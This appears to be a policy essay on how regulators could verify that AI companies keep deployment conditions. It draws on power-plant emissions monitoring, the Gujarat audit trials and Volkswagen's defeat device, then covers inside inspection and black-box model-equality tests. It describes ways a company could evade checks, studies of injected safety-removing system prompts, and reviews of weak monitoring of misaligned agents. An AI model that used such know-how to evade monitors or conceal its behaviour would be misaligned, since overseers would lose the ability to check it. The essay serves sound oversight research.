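where E is in pounds, C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm) and Q is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. The operator sends the hourly figures to the EPA every quarter, an official of the company certifies them under penalty of law, and the EPA publishes the data.

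The plant owns and runs these instruments, so the rules include several tests of their accuracy. Every day the operator feeds the analyser gas of a known concentration and checks the reading. Every quarter it repeats this at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, a testing team brings its own equipment and measures the chimney gas alongside the plant's monitor, using a method that the EPA has specified. This is known as a relative accuracy test, and requires at least nine paired measurements. The result is

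RA = (|d| + |cc|) / R × 100%

where d is the average difference between the two sets of readings, cc is a margin for random variation, and R is the average reading by the reference method. A sulphur dioxide monitor normally passes if the result is 10% or less, and can go a full year until its next test if the result is 7.5% or less.

Suppose the testing team's readings average 400 ppm, the plant's monitor averages 384, and the margin for random variation is 8. The relative accuracy is (16 + 8) / 400, or 6%, so the monitor passes. But it reads 16 ppm low, which is more than the margin for random variation, so the operator must multiply the monitor's later readings by 1 + 16/384, or about 1.04. If the monitor had read high by the same amount, the operator could not have adjusted its readings down under the rules. The plant therefore has a reason to keep its monitor accurate, since only errors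 in the plant's favour are corrected.

### What a missing hour costs

An operator might still be tempted to let the monitor fail when emissions are high. To discourage this, Part 75 requires a substitute value for every hour of missing data, and the substitute becomes less favourable to the operator as the monitor's availability falls. Availability is the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours for which the monitor produced valid data.

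For example, suppose a unit's sulphur dioxide monitor breaks down for ten hours while its flow monitor keeps working. The flow is 60 million cubic feet an hour. The concentration was 400 ppm in the hour before the breakdown and 420 ppm in the hour after, an average of 410 ppm. Over the previous 720 hours of valid data, the 95th percentile was 600 ppm and the maximum was 800 ppm. The operator has to work out in advance the highest concentration the unit could produce on its fuel, which is 2,000 ppm here. The table shows what the operator must report.

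| Monitor availability | Substitute value for a ten-hour gap | Concentration | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | 410 ppm | 20.4 tons |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 600 ppm | 29.9 tons |
| 80% to 90% | Maximum of the last 720 valid hours | 800 ppm | 39.8 tons |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | 2,000 ppm | 99.6 tons |

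At 94% availability, the operator has to surrender about 9.5 extra allowances because of the breakdown. Below 80%, it has to surrender about 79. The EPA can count the missing hours without having to prove that the operator caused the gap or had anything to hide, and without knowing the true emissions.

The penalty has weaknesses. When availability is 95% or more, the operator can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours on either side, so a short breakdown could hide a spike without penalty. A unit that runs all year can lose 438 hours of data before its availability drops below 95%. The penalty also depends on the price of an allowance. Allowances in this programme once cost hundreds of dollars, but by the early 2020s they were selling for less than a dollar at the EPA's auctions. At that price, 79 extra tons would cost the operator very little, though false records could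 still lead to prosecution.

### What field trials found

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator's partners assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements shortly afterwards. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

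Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in chimney gas, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

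The trial is unusually convincing because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution themselves. It is less clear which part of the new system mattered most, because plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system failed more because of who hired and paid the auditors than because they lacked skill.

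More frequent visits achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes a trial on 960 Gujarat plants in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of half the plants. It had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors chose their own targets, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme polluters, which were the only plants the regulator was likely to punish severely. Using a model, the researchers estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

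Random checks are still useful. In the audit trial, random repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest. A random sample is also the only simple way to estimate how many plants are breaking a rule, since a sample of suspected offenders will exaggerate the number. The goal of the inspection trial was to reduce pollution, and for that it helped to know which plants to inspect and to have a penalty ready.

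Predictable checks have a different weakness, because polluters can time their emissions to avoid them. Many US air monitors measure particles only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and off. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The six-day cycle moves through every day of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. The gap was wider when an area was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days.

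The 1.6% effect is small, and satellites can't show which factories or drivers changed their behaviour. But the monitors in this study measured the air of a whole area, where no single polluter had much control over the result. A plant that knows when inspectors will visit its own chimney has more to gain from cutting its emissions that day. Hourly monitoring removes that opportunity because the operator can't choose which hours count.

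### Two failures

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, technical specifications and good ratings. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube on top of its reactor vessel found a football-sized hole in the steel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through the crack for years and eaten through about 17 centimetres of metal, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

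The plant's licence allowed no leakage at all through the walls of the cooling system, but nobody could measure this directly. Instruments measured the total amount of coolant escaping from unknown places. The limit for that total was one gallon a minute, and the leak was far too small to exceed it. But rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors so often that workers were changing them every day or two, and rust-coloured deposits of acid had built up on the vessel. The NRC's inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant.

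The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the regulator. In 2001, after cracks appeared at similar plants, the NRC asked the company about its past inspections of the vessel. FirstEnergy's answers did not make clear that acid deposits had hidden parts of the surface. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements.

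An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they already knew about boric acid corrosion. More information would not necessarily have helped, since inspectors needed to connect a dirty filter in one part of the plant with a crack in another. The 2026 reforms raise the same issue, because NRC staff recommended spending fewer hours on reviewing this corrosion, citing surveys and the industry's good performance. They kept the wider inspection of reactor barriers largely unchanged because the potential risk is so high.

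Volkswagen deliberately cheated on US emissions tests. Regulators certified new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed and public schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide contained the software, nearly half a million of them in the United States.

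The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars were almost never in the same state on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. The researchers had not been looking for cheating and could not explain the results, which they published in May 2014. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that didn't solve the problem. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its cars for the following year.

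### Why a plant is comparatively easy to check

Because a power station stays in one place, inspectors can return to the same pump or chimney for years, learn what is normal there and notice changes. The EPA can also count the chimneys, so a company could not easily keep a clean one for inspections and use a dirty one the rest of the time. Volkswagen's cars were harder to supervise because regulators tested a few cars while millions of others were on the road.

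A plant also changes slowly, so inspection findings are usually still accurate a month later. Most US reactors stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and operators do much of their major work during those stops. Reporting changes every two years is therefore tolerable, although San Onofre's new steam generators failed in less than two years.

Many of the conditions concern a physical quantity, such as a pressure or the concentration of a gas. The definition of such a quantity does not depend on the operator, so a second instrument can check the first. In Gujarat, independent engineers could show that an auditor's report was false by measuring emissions from the same chimney again. Compliance is harder to confirm without such a measurement, even at a plant, as the ban on tiny leaks at Davis-Besse showed.

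Finally, a plant's records are hard to fake convincingly. A coal station's reported sulphur dioxide has to be consistent with the sulphur in its fuel, the amount of fuel it burned and the electricity it sold, and other companies hold some of those records. To hide a year of emissions far above its limit, an operator would have to falsify thousands of hourly readings and several sets of documents, probably with help from employees who could go to prison for it. Volkswagen, by contrast, could write its test-cheating software once and copy it into every car at almost no cost.

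## The case for inspectors and auditors inside AI companies

To run a model, its developer has to keep much of the information that a checker needs: which accounts may use the model, which version each data centre is running, how the classifiers are set, and who changed a setting and when. An outsider checking a condition such as "only vetted security teams may use this" would have to find out who millions of users are, but an inspector inside the company could check a large part of it by comparing a list of accounts with a list of approvals. Supporters of inspection therefore want regulators to send people with a legal right to see these records, instead of guessing at their contents from the model's answers.

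The idea had broad support by autumn 2026, including from companies it would affect. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The next day, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and argued for a law to require them. OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others, including Consumer Reports, insisted that audits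 be mandatory and independent.

These proposals are mostly about catastrophic risk, where inspectors have to judge whether a model is safe enough, and experts disagree about that. Conditions on a release ought to be easier to inspect, because inspectors only have to establish what the company did.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a regulator has approved a model on three conditions. The public may use it only with a particular set of classifiers in place, only listed organisations may use it without them, and no customer may fine-tune it. An inspector with access to the company's records, systems and staff could check compliance as follows.

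The inspector begins by listing every place that serves the model, including the company's own apps and API, cloud resellers, any copies in customers' own clouds, and the company's internal tools. The software that assigns models to machines will have an inventory, which the inspector can compare with reseller contracts and data-centre leases. If the inspector misses a location, the later checks will cover only part of the service.

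At each location, the inspector computes a hash of the weights to confirm that they are the approved ones. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file gives a different string. The regulator records the hash when it approves the model, and the inspector computes it again from the files in use. A machine that processes a gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes to hash a one-terabyte model.

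Companies often compress weights or split them across chips to serve them faster, and every converted copy has a different hash, so the regulator would have to approve each version or the exact conversion procedure. A matching file on disk also doesn't prove that the chips have loaded that file. Attestation, a signed statement by the chip, is meant to provide that proof. The system prompt, classifiers and routing rules need hashes too, since changing any of them can violate a condition even if the weights stay the same.

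The inspector next reads the change history, where software teams normally record each change to a live service, who made it and who approved it. The inspector looks for periods when a classifier was off, exceptions for particular accounts, and emergency changes that nobody reversed. This history matters more than the settings on the day of the visit, because the company could have corrected those settings that morning.

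The inspector then draws random samples of accounts and requests, using numbers that the company did not choose. Checking every organisation is practical when 100 are listed, but the inspector has to sample a larger tier. If 20 of 2,000 accounts lack a valid approval, a random sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For each sampled request, the inspector checks that the account was entitled to the version it reached and that the classifiers ran.

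Staff can explain what the records leave out. An on-call engineer will know how to switch off a classifier in an emergency, and a salesperson may know of a customer with special terms. The inspector should interview them separately and compare their answers with the change history. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

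Finally, the inspector returns without warning. A software company could prepare for a scheduled visit much faster than a factory. But even unannounced visits to an office would achieve little if staff could restore the approved settings while the inspector was signing in. It would be better to give inspectors permanent read-only access to the change history and to copy new entries immediately to a store that the company cannot edit.

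### Testing whether the records are complete

A company could pass all of these checks while serving a secret customer from machines missing from its inventory. The inspector therefore has to test whether the request logs are complete by comparing them with records the company keeps for other reasons.

Billing records are the most precise of these. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so each customer's bill should match the tokens in that customer's logs. A paid account with no logged requests needs an explanation. Billing records can't be used to find a customer who gets the service free, such as a business partner or an investor.

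Computing records cover free use as well. If N chips each produce r tokens a second for t seconds, the total output should be about N × r × t. For example, 10,000 chips running for a day at 1,000 tokens a second each should produce 864 billion tokens. If the logs contain only 800 billion, 64 billion are missing, equivalent to about 64 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

Some of that gap will have innocent causes, such as idle chips, failed requests and internal tests. The rate r also varies with the length of the requests. If the inspector can estimate output only to within 10%, the margin of error is 86 billion tokens, larger than the gap. The comparison would expose a large unrecorded service but could easily miss one customer making a few thousand requests a day.

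Two further tests help detect small omissions from the logs. The service can number every request as it arrives and send the latest number to the regulator each hour, so that deleting a request later leaves a gap in the sequence. The inspector can also send requests through ordinary customer accounts and look for them in the logs. If 300 such requests, spread randomly across the public service, all turn up, the inspector can be 95% confident that the logs omit less than 1% of that traffic. The second test works only if the company can't recognise the inspector's accounts, and it doesn't cover private channels.

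Some of the records belong to resellers such as Amazon, so an inspector with rights only over Anthropic could not reconcile them. A regulator would also need the right to see these records, or would have to make access to them a condition of selling through resellers.

### How an AI company differs from a plant

The procedure borrows heavily from nuclear and industrial inspection, but inspectors would face different difficulties at an AI company.

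| | Nuclear or coal-fired plant | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One fixed site with a countable number of reactors or chimneys | Offices, many data centres and several resellers; staff can copy a model to new machines within hours |
| Speed of change | Much of the major work waits for planned stops, every 18 to 24 months at most US reactors | Staff can change a prompt, classifier or route at any time; Anthropic replaced one Fable 5 safeguard two days after release |
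| What is measured | Physical quantities that a second instrument can check | Accounts, versions and blocked requests, which the company's own software counts |
| What a resident can see | Equipment, tests, the control room and paper or digital records | Almost nothing without an account on the company's systems; with one, records from every site |
| What a shutdown costs | Lost electricity sales, while other plants on the grid fill the gap | Lost service for every user at once, but staff can close one tier or feature and leave the rest running |

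The last row partly favours AI inspection. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $1 million in sales each day it is shut, and restarting it takes time. Turning off Fable 5 in June directly affected far more people than a reactor shutdown does, but a regulator that found unlisted organisations using an unrestricted model could order the company to close those accounts the same afternoon. The regulator's threat to act is more believable because the remedy can be narrow.

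Digital records also allow an inspector to examine every change to the service, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear reactor has to choose which pump tests to watch. However, an AI company's electricity and chip use show little about who its customers were, so they are less useful for checking its records than fuel deliveries are for checking a coal station's.

### An AI version of the nuclear change rule

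An inspector can't judge the change history without knowing which changes the company was allowed to make. The nuclear change rule sorts changes by their effect on risk, but a rule for AI could list most changes by type, since the same few types recur.

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Serve new or retrained weights | Ask first |
| Open fine-tuning to any customer, or release the weights | Ask first |
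| Create a user tier or relax the criteria for joining one | Ask first |
| Remove a classifier, or let through measurably more of a fixed set of dangerous requests | Ask first |
| Sell through a platform whose records the inspector can't see | Ask first |
| Keep logs for less time | Ask first |
| Compress approved weights or rewrite the system prompt | Run the fixed tests, record the results and report within a week |
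| Add an organisation that meets the approved criteria | Update the list the same day |
| Tighten a safeguard | Act at once and report within a day |

Developers should report a new safeguard even when it is tighter than the old one, because users may be unable to see it, as with the one that Anthropic replaced in June. The entry on classifiers leaves the most room for argument, much as the word "minimal" did at San Onofre. Suppose the old and new versions are each tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the old one blocks 99%. A difference of less than about 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A developer could make several small reductions that each pass, so the regulator should compare every version with the one it originally approved rather than with the previous one.

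US legislators have drafted part of such a rule. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of a model's weights and a new feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. But the developer would only have to publish a report before or when it made such a change, whereas a nuclear operator has to wait for permission. It is also unclear whether quietly making a classifier less sensitive would count.

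### Which laws would let inspectors in

Three bills in Congress, none of them law as of early December 2026, would give outsiders some of the access that inspection requires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the checking.

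The SAFE AI Act, which comes closest to resident inspection, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes Maloy as saying that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. Models can change much faster than that, and Fable 5 went through three versions in its first five months.

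Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Deployment conditions would fit naturally into that approval. But MONITOR would leave the assessments to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies. If both bills passed, the government inspectors provided by SAFE could check whether developers were meeting the conditions of their MONITOR approvals.

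The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations. The House referred one version to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text is the most detailed on how private checks could work, though some details may have changed.

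Under that text, a developer above a certain size would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The largest developers would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold for these developers at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about five companies would qualify.

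The verification organisation would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them. The department could order extra assessments, either to repeat earlier work or to follow up a substantial modification. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

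These checks would assess whether a company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. They would cover a deployment condition only if the framework or the assessment included it. Another part of the House text comes closer to the kind of conditions that officials set in 2026. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could order restrictions on a model for particular categories of people, particular uses or particular access channels. The order would also apply by default to fine-tuned versions of the model. It would have to state the restrictions and what would end them, which is much more than the public learned about the limits on GPT-5.6.

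### The White House accord

Auditors will probably first enter AI companies through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the findings of both the team and the auditor (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

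In December each company agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord could still help with checking conditions, because an auditor who examines whether a company's controls work during deployment will need to see many of the same settings and logs. But the published terms concern controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, with no mention of lists of permitted users, so a company could satisfy its auditor while giving access to an organisation that isn't on the list.

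### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer, and it can fine the developer for incorrect or misleading answers. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

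artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Commission's enforcement could begin. Developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to keep records of their risk management for at least ten years, and to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. These include versions with minimal safeguards, which would be useful for finding out what a classifier is holding back.

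These powers would let the Commission obtain change histories and access lists, but the three articles don't provide for resident inspectors or surprise visits to a company's offices. The Commission asks for specific information, sets a deadline and receives what the company sends. This process works well for checking a suspicion but less well for discovering an arrangement unknown outside the company.

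### What reviewers found when companies let them in

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run the closest thing to a trial of inside access. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

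This supports the case for access fairly directly, because readers of the public report would have formed a more favorable impression of the monitoring. Two days later METR published another exercise, in which researchers with deep access to OpenAI found gaps in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. However, both companies had agreed to the work, and neither review tested compliance with a condition on who could use a model. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so good access did not settle whether the risk was higher.

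*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A regulator could use a lower level for conditions that a company has little reason to break. It would need a level near the top to rule out a secret customer, because a company with one would deliberately hide the evidence.

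### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Gujarat audit trial showed how much auditors' honesty can depend on who hires and pays them. The July FRONTIER text adopts some protections. It would bar an annual auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. A verification organisation would have to show its independence from the industry to get a licence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organisations remain independent.

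But the developer would still choose the organisation and normally pay it. There are only about five large clients, so a verifier that lost one could lose a fifth of the market. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove this pressure, because a company can pay its auditor in full and hire a more lenient one the next year.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with technology that moves faster than the law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. The FRONTIER text does this partly by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. That gives verifiers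 a reason to be strict about visible failures, but much less reason to look for an unlisted customer who causes no harm that anyone notices.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests instead that, with so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself if its agencies had the capacity. It might be faster and more independent. As a compromise, the regulator could assign private auditors at random and pay them from a fee on developers. The Gujarat evidence favours either arrangement over letting companies choose their own auditors.

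Finding enough qualified people would be difficult under any of them. Chiodo argues that an audit team can't audit a role on the development team without an expert in that role. AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how governments can check AI companies' claims, notes that one of its contributors has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. The shortage is less severe for deployment conditions, though, because ordinary computer auditors, at banks for example, already compare access lists with approvals and review changes to live systems. Only a few steps, such as judging whether a classifier has become weaker, need someone who understands frontier models.

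### Privacy, trade secrets and loyalty

People tell AI models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, and few expect a government inspector to read these conversations. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to audits in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, saying they threatened trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

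Inspectors can avoid much of the privacy problem by not reading conversations where they don't need to. They need only the account's identity, the time, the model version and the classifier's decision to check that a listed account reached the right version and that the classifiers ran. They would have to read some conversations to find out whether the model gave forbidden help. The company could remove names first and let them read only a small random sample on its premises, but this would give it some control over the evidence. Inspectors would have no conversations to read for customers whose requests the company does not keep.

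Protecting trade secrets can also weaken an audit. The House text would let a developer forbid note-taking and copying during the yearly audit and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. An auditor who found a suspicious entry might then have nothing to show the regulator. The rules for verification organisations are better on this point because they would require security measures to be narrowly tailored and the report to describe any important limit on access. Officials would then at least know what the organisation had been unable to examine.

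Amodei's proposal for evaluators at Anthropic would let the company redact sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks even reserving this right concedes too much. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One solution is to let the company redact only the public version, while the regulator receives the full text.

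Inspectors may come to side with the company, and this is the hardest problem to solve by rule. Edwards called embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo described how auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. A regulator could follow the NRC in limiting inspectors' time at one site, perhaps to a year or two, and could have a separate team repeat a random share of their work. Banning inspectors from joining a company soon after inspecting it would also help, but it would make the job less attractive to specialists those companies want to hire.

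## The case for testing the public service from outside

Inspectors who work inside an AI company may come to side with it, but a tester who only uses the public service never has to meet the staff. A regulator can open an account, pay like any other customer and check whether the service is running the approved model, all without the developer's permission or advance notice. Nobody has to read users' conversations, because the tester sees only the answers to their own questions. The regulator can test a reseller such as Amazon's Bedrock in the same way, even if its inspectors have no right to see the reseller's records.

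Asking a model what it is doesn't work. Cai and colleagues told three models in a system prompt that they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally repeated the claim. Benchmark scores don't help much more, because compressed copies of a model scored almost the same as the originals. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical comparisons of many answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

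A language model generates text partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. A checker therefore sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = A + B − 2C

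A is the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, B is the same for two answers from the service, and C is the average similarity between one answer from each. If the same model produced both sets, C should be about as large as A and B, so the result will be close to zero. To measure similarity, the researchers line up two answers, y and y′, and count the positions where they match:

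k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The term in the sum is 1 where the two answers have the same token or character, and 0 where they differ.

Suppose a checker asks each model five times to name a colour. The reference copy answers "blue" every time, while the service answers "blue" once and "red" four times. Each word counts as one token, so two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. All the reference answers match each other, so A is 1. Six of the ten possible pairs of service answers match, so B is 0.6. Of the 25 pairs with one answer from each model, five match, so C is 0.2. The MMD is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

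A permutation test shows whether 1.2 is unusually large. The checker pools the ten answers and splits them into two groups of five in every possible way, ignoring where they came from. If one model had produced all ten, every split would be equally likely. Of the 252 possible splits, 12 give an MMD of at least 1.2, so chance would produce a difference this large 4.8% of the time. A checker who had decided beforehand to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude, narrowly, that the models differ. A real test uses longer answers to many prompts, compares only answers to the same prompt, and tries perhaps 1,000 random splits instead of all of them.

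A test's power is its chance of catching a real difference, and when power is low, a pass means little. A checker who wants positive evidence that two models are alike can use an equivalence test, which assumes they differ by more than a chosen margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops versions based on the MMD. A regulator would still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. *DiFR* (2025) points out that such comparisons check only that answers are consistent with the reference model's distribution. They can't establish which model wrote a particular answer.

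### Audits of commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the MMD test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. More than half the time, it also detected a model they had trained further on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. A checker may therefore be able to detect unapproved retraining without knowing what it was for.

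They then audited 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They passed any service that matched the reference model at either of two common levels of numerical precision, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the researchers published their code and a large set of answers, so others can repeat the work.

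Undisclosed differences were evidently common, but the test could not identify their causes. A company might have compressed the model, added a prompt, made a mistake in its software or switched to another model.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, looked for changes closer to those that would worry a safety regulator. For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, they took one answer from the service and ranked it among 100 answers from the reference copy by how predictable its words were. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. They secretly added system prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits, and varied the share of answers affected from none to all. Averaged over all these shares, the test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples.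 But for two of the three models they compressed, it almost never detected rounding to 8 bits.

### Why an honest service can fail

Cai and colleagues compared answers from commercial services with those from a local copy of the model and never got an exact match in 100 attempts, even with the randomness switched off. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. Many companies compress weights to save memory, discourage repeated words or add their own system prompt. A company may also be testing a new version on some customers.

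Some of the causes are trivial. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, one service left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged that service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing models' actions instead of their words. They offered a model several equivalent tools, such as three programs that could each create a calendar entry, and recorded which one it chose. With 20 such tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models. The researchers then added harmless system prompts to five models without changing their weights. Their test wrongly reported a different model in one of 15 cases, compared with ten for the MMD test and eight for the rank test. When the system prompt was a single space, the MMD test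 wrongly reported a different model for three of the five.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead built the honest variation into the test. They calculated how improbable each answer was under the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, minus the logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that point. Answers from the claimed model usually score near zero, and few score above 3. Serving settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few extreme ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the assumed temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the whole batch looked typical. Then they counted the answers that still scored above 3 and compared that count with the counts the claimed model produced under 16 to 19 legitimate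 configurations. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, they flagged a service if more than seven answers in 200 scored above 3.

The researchers ran this test on 26 services they classed as honest, based on published settings and a short check. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The rate depended heavily on which configurations the researchers counted as legitimate. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%.

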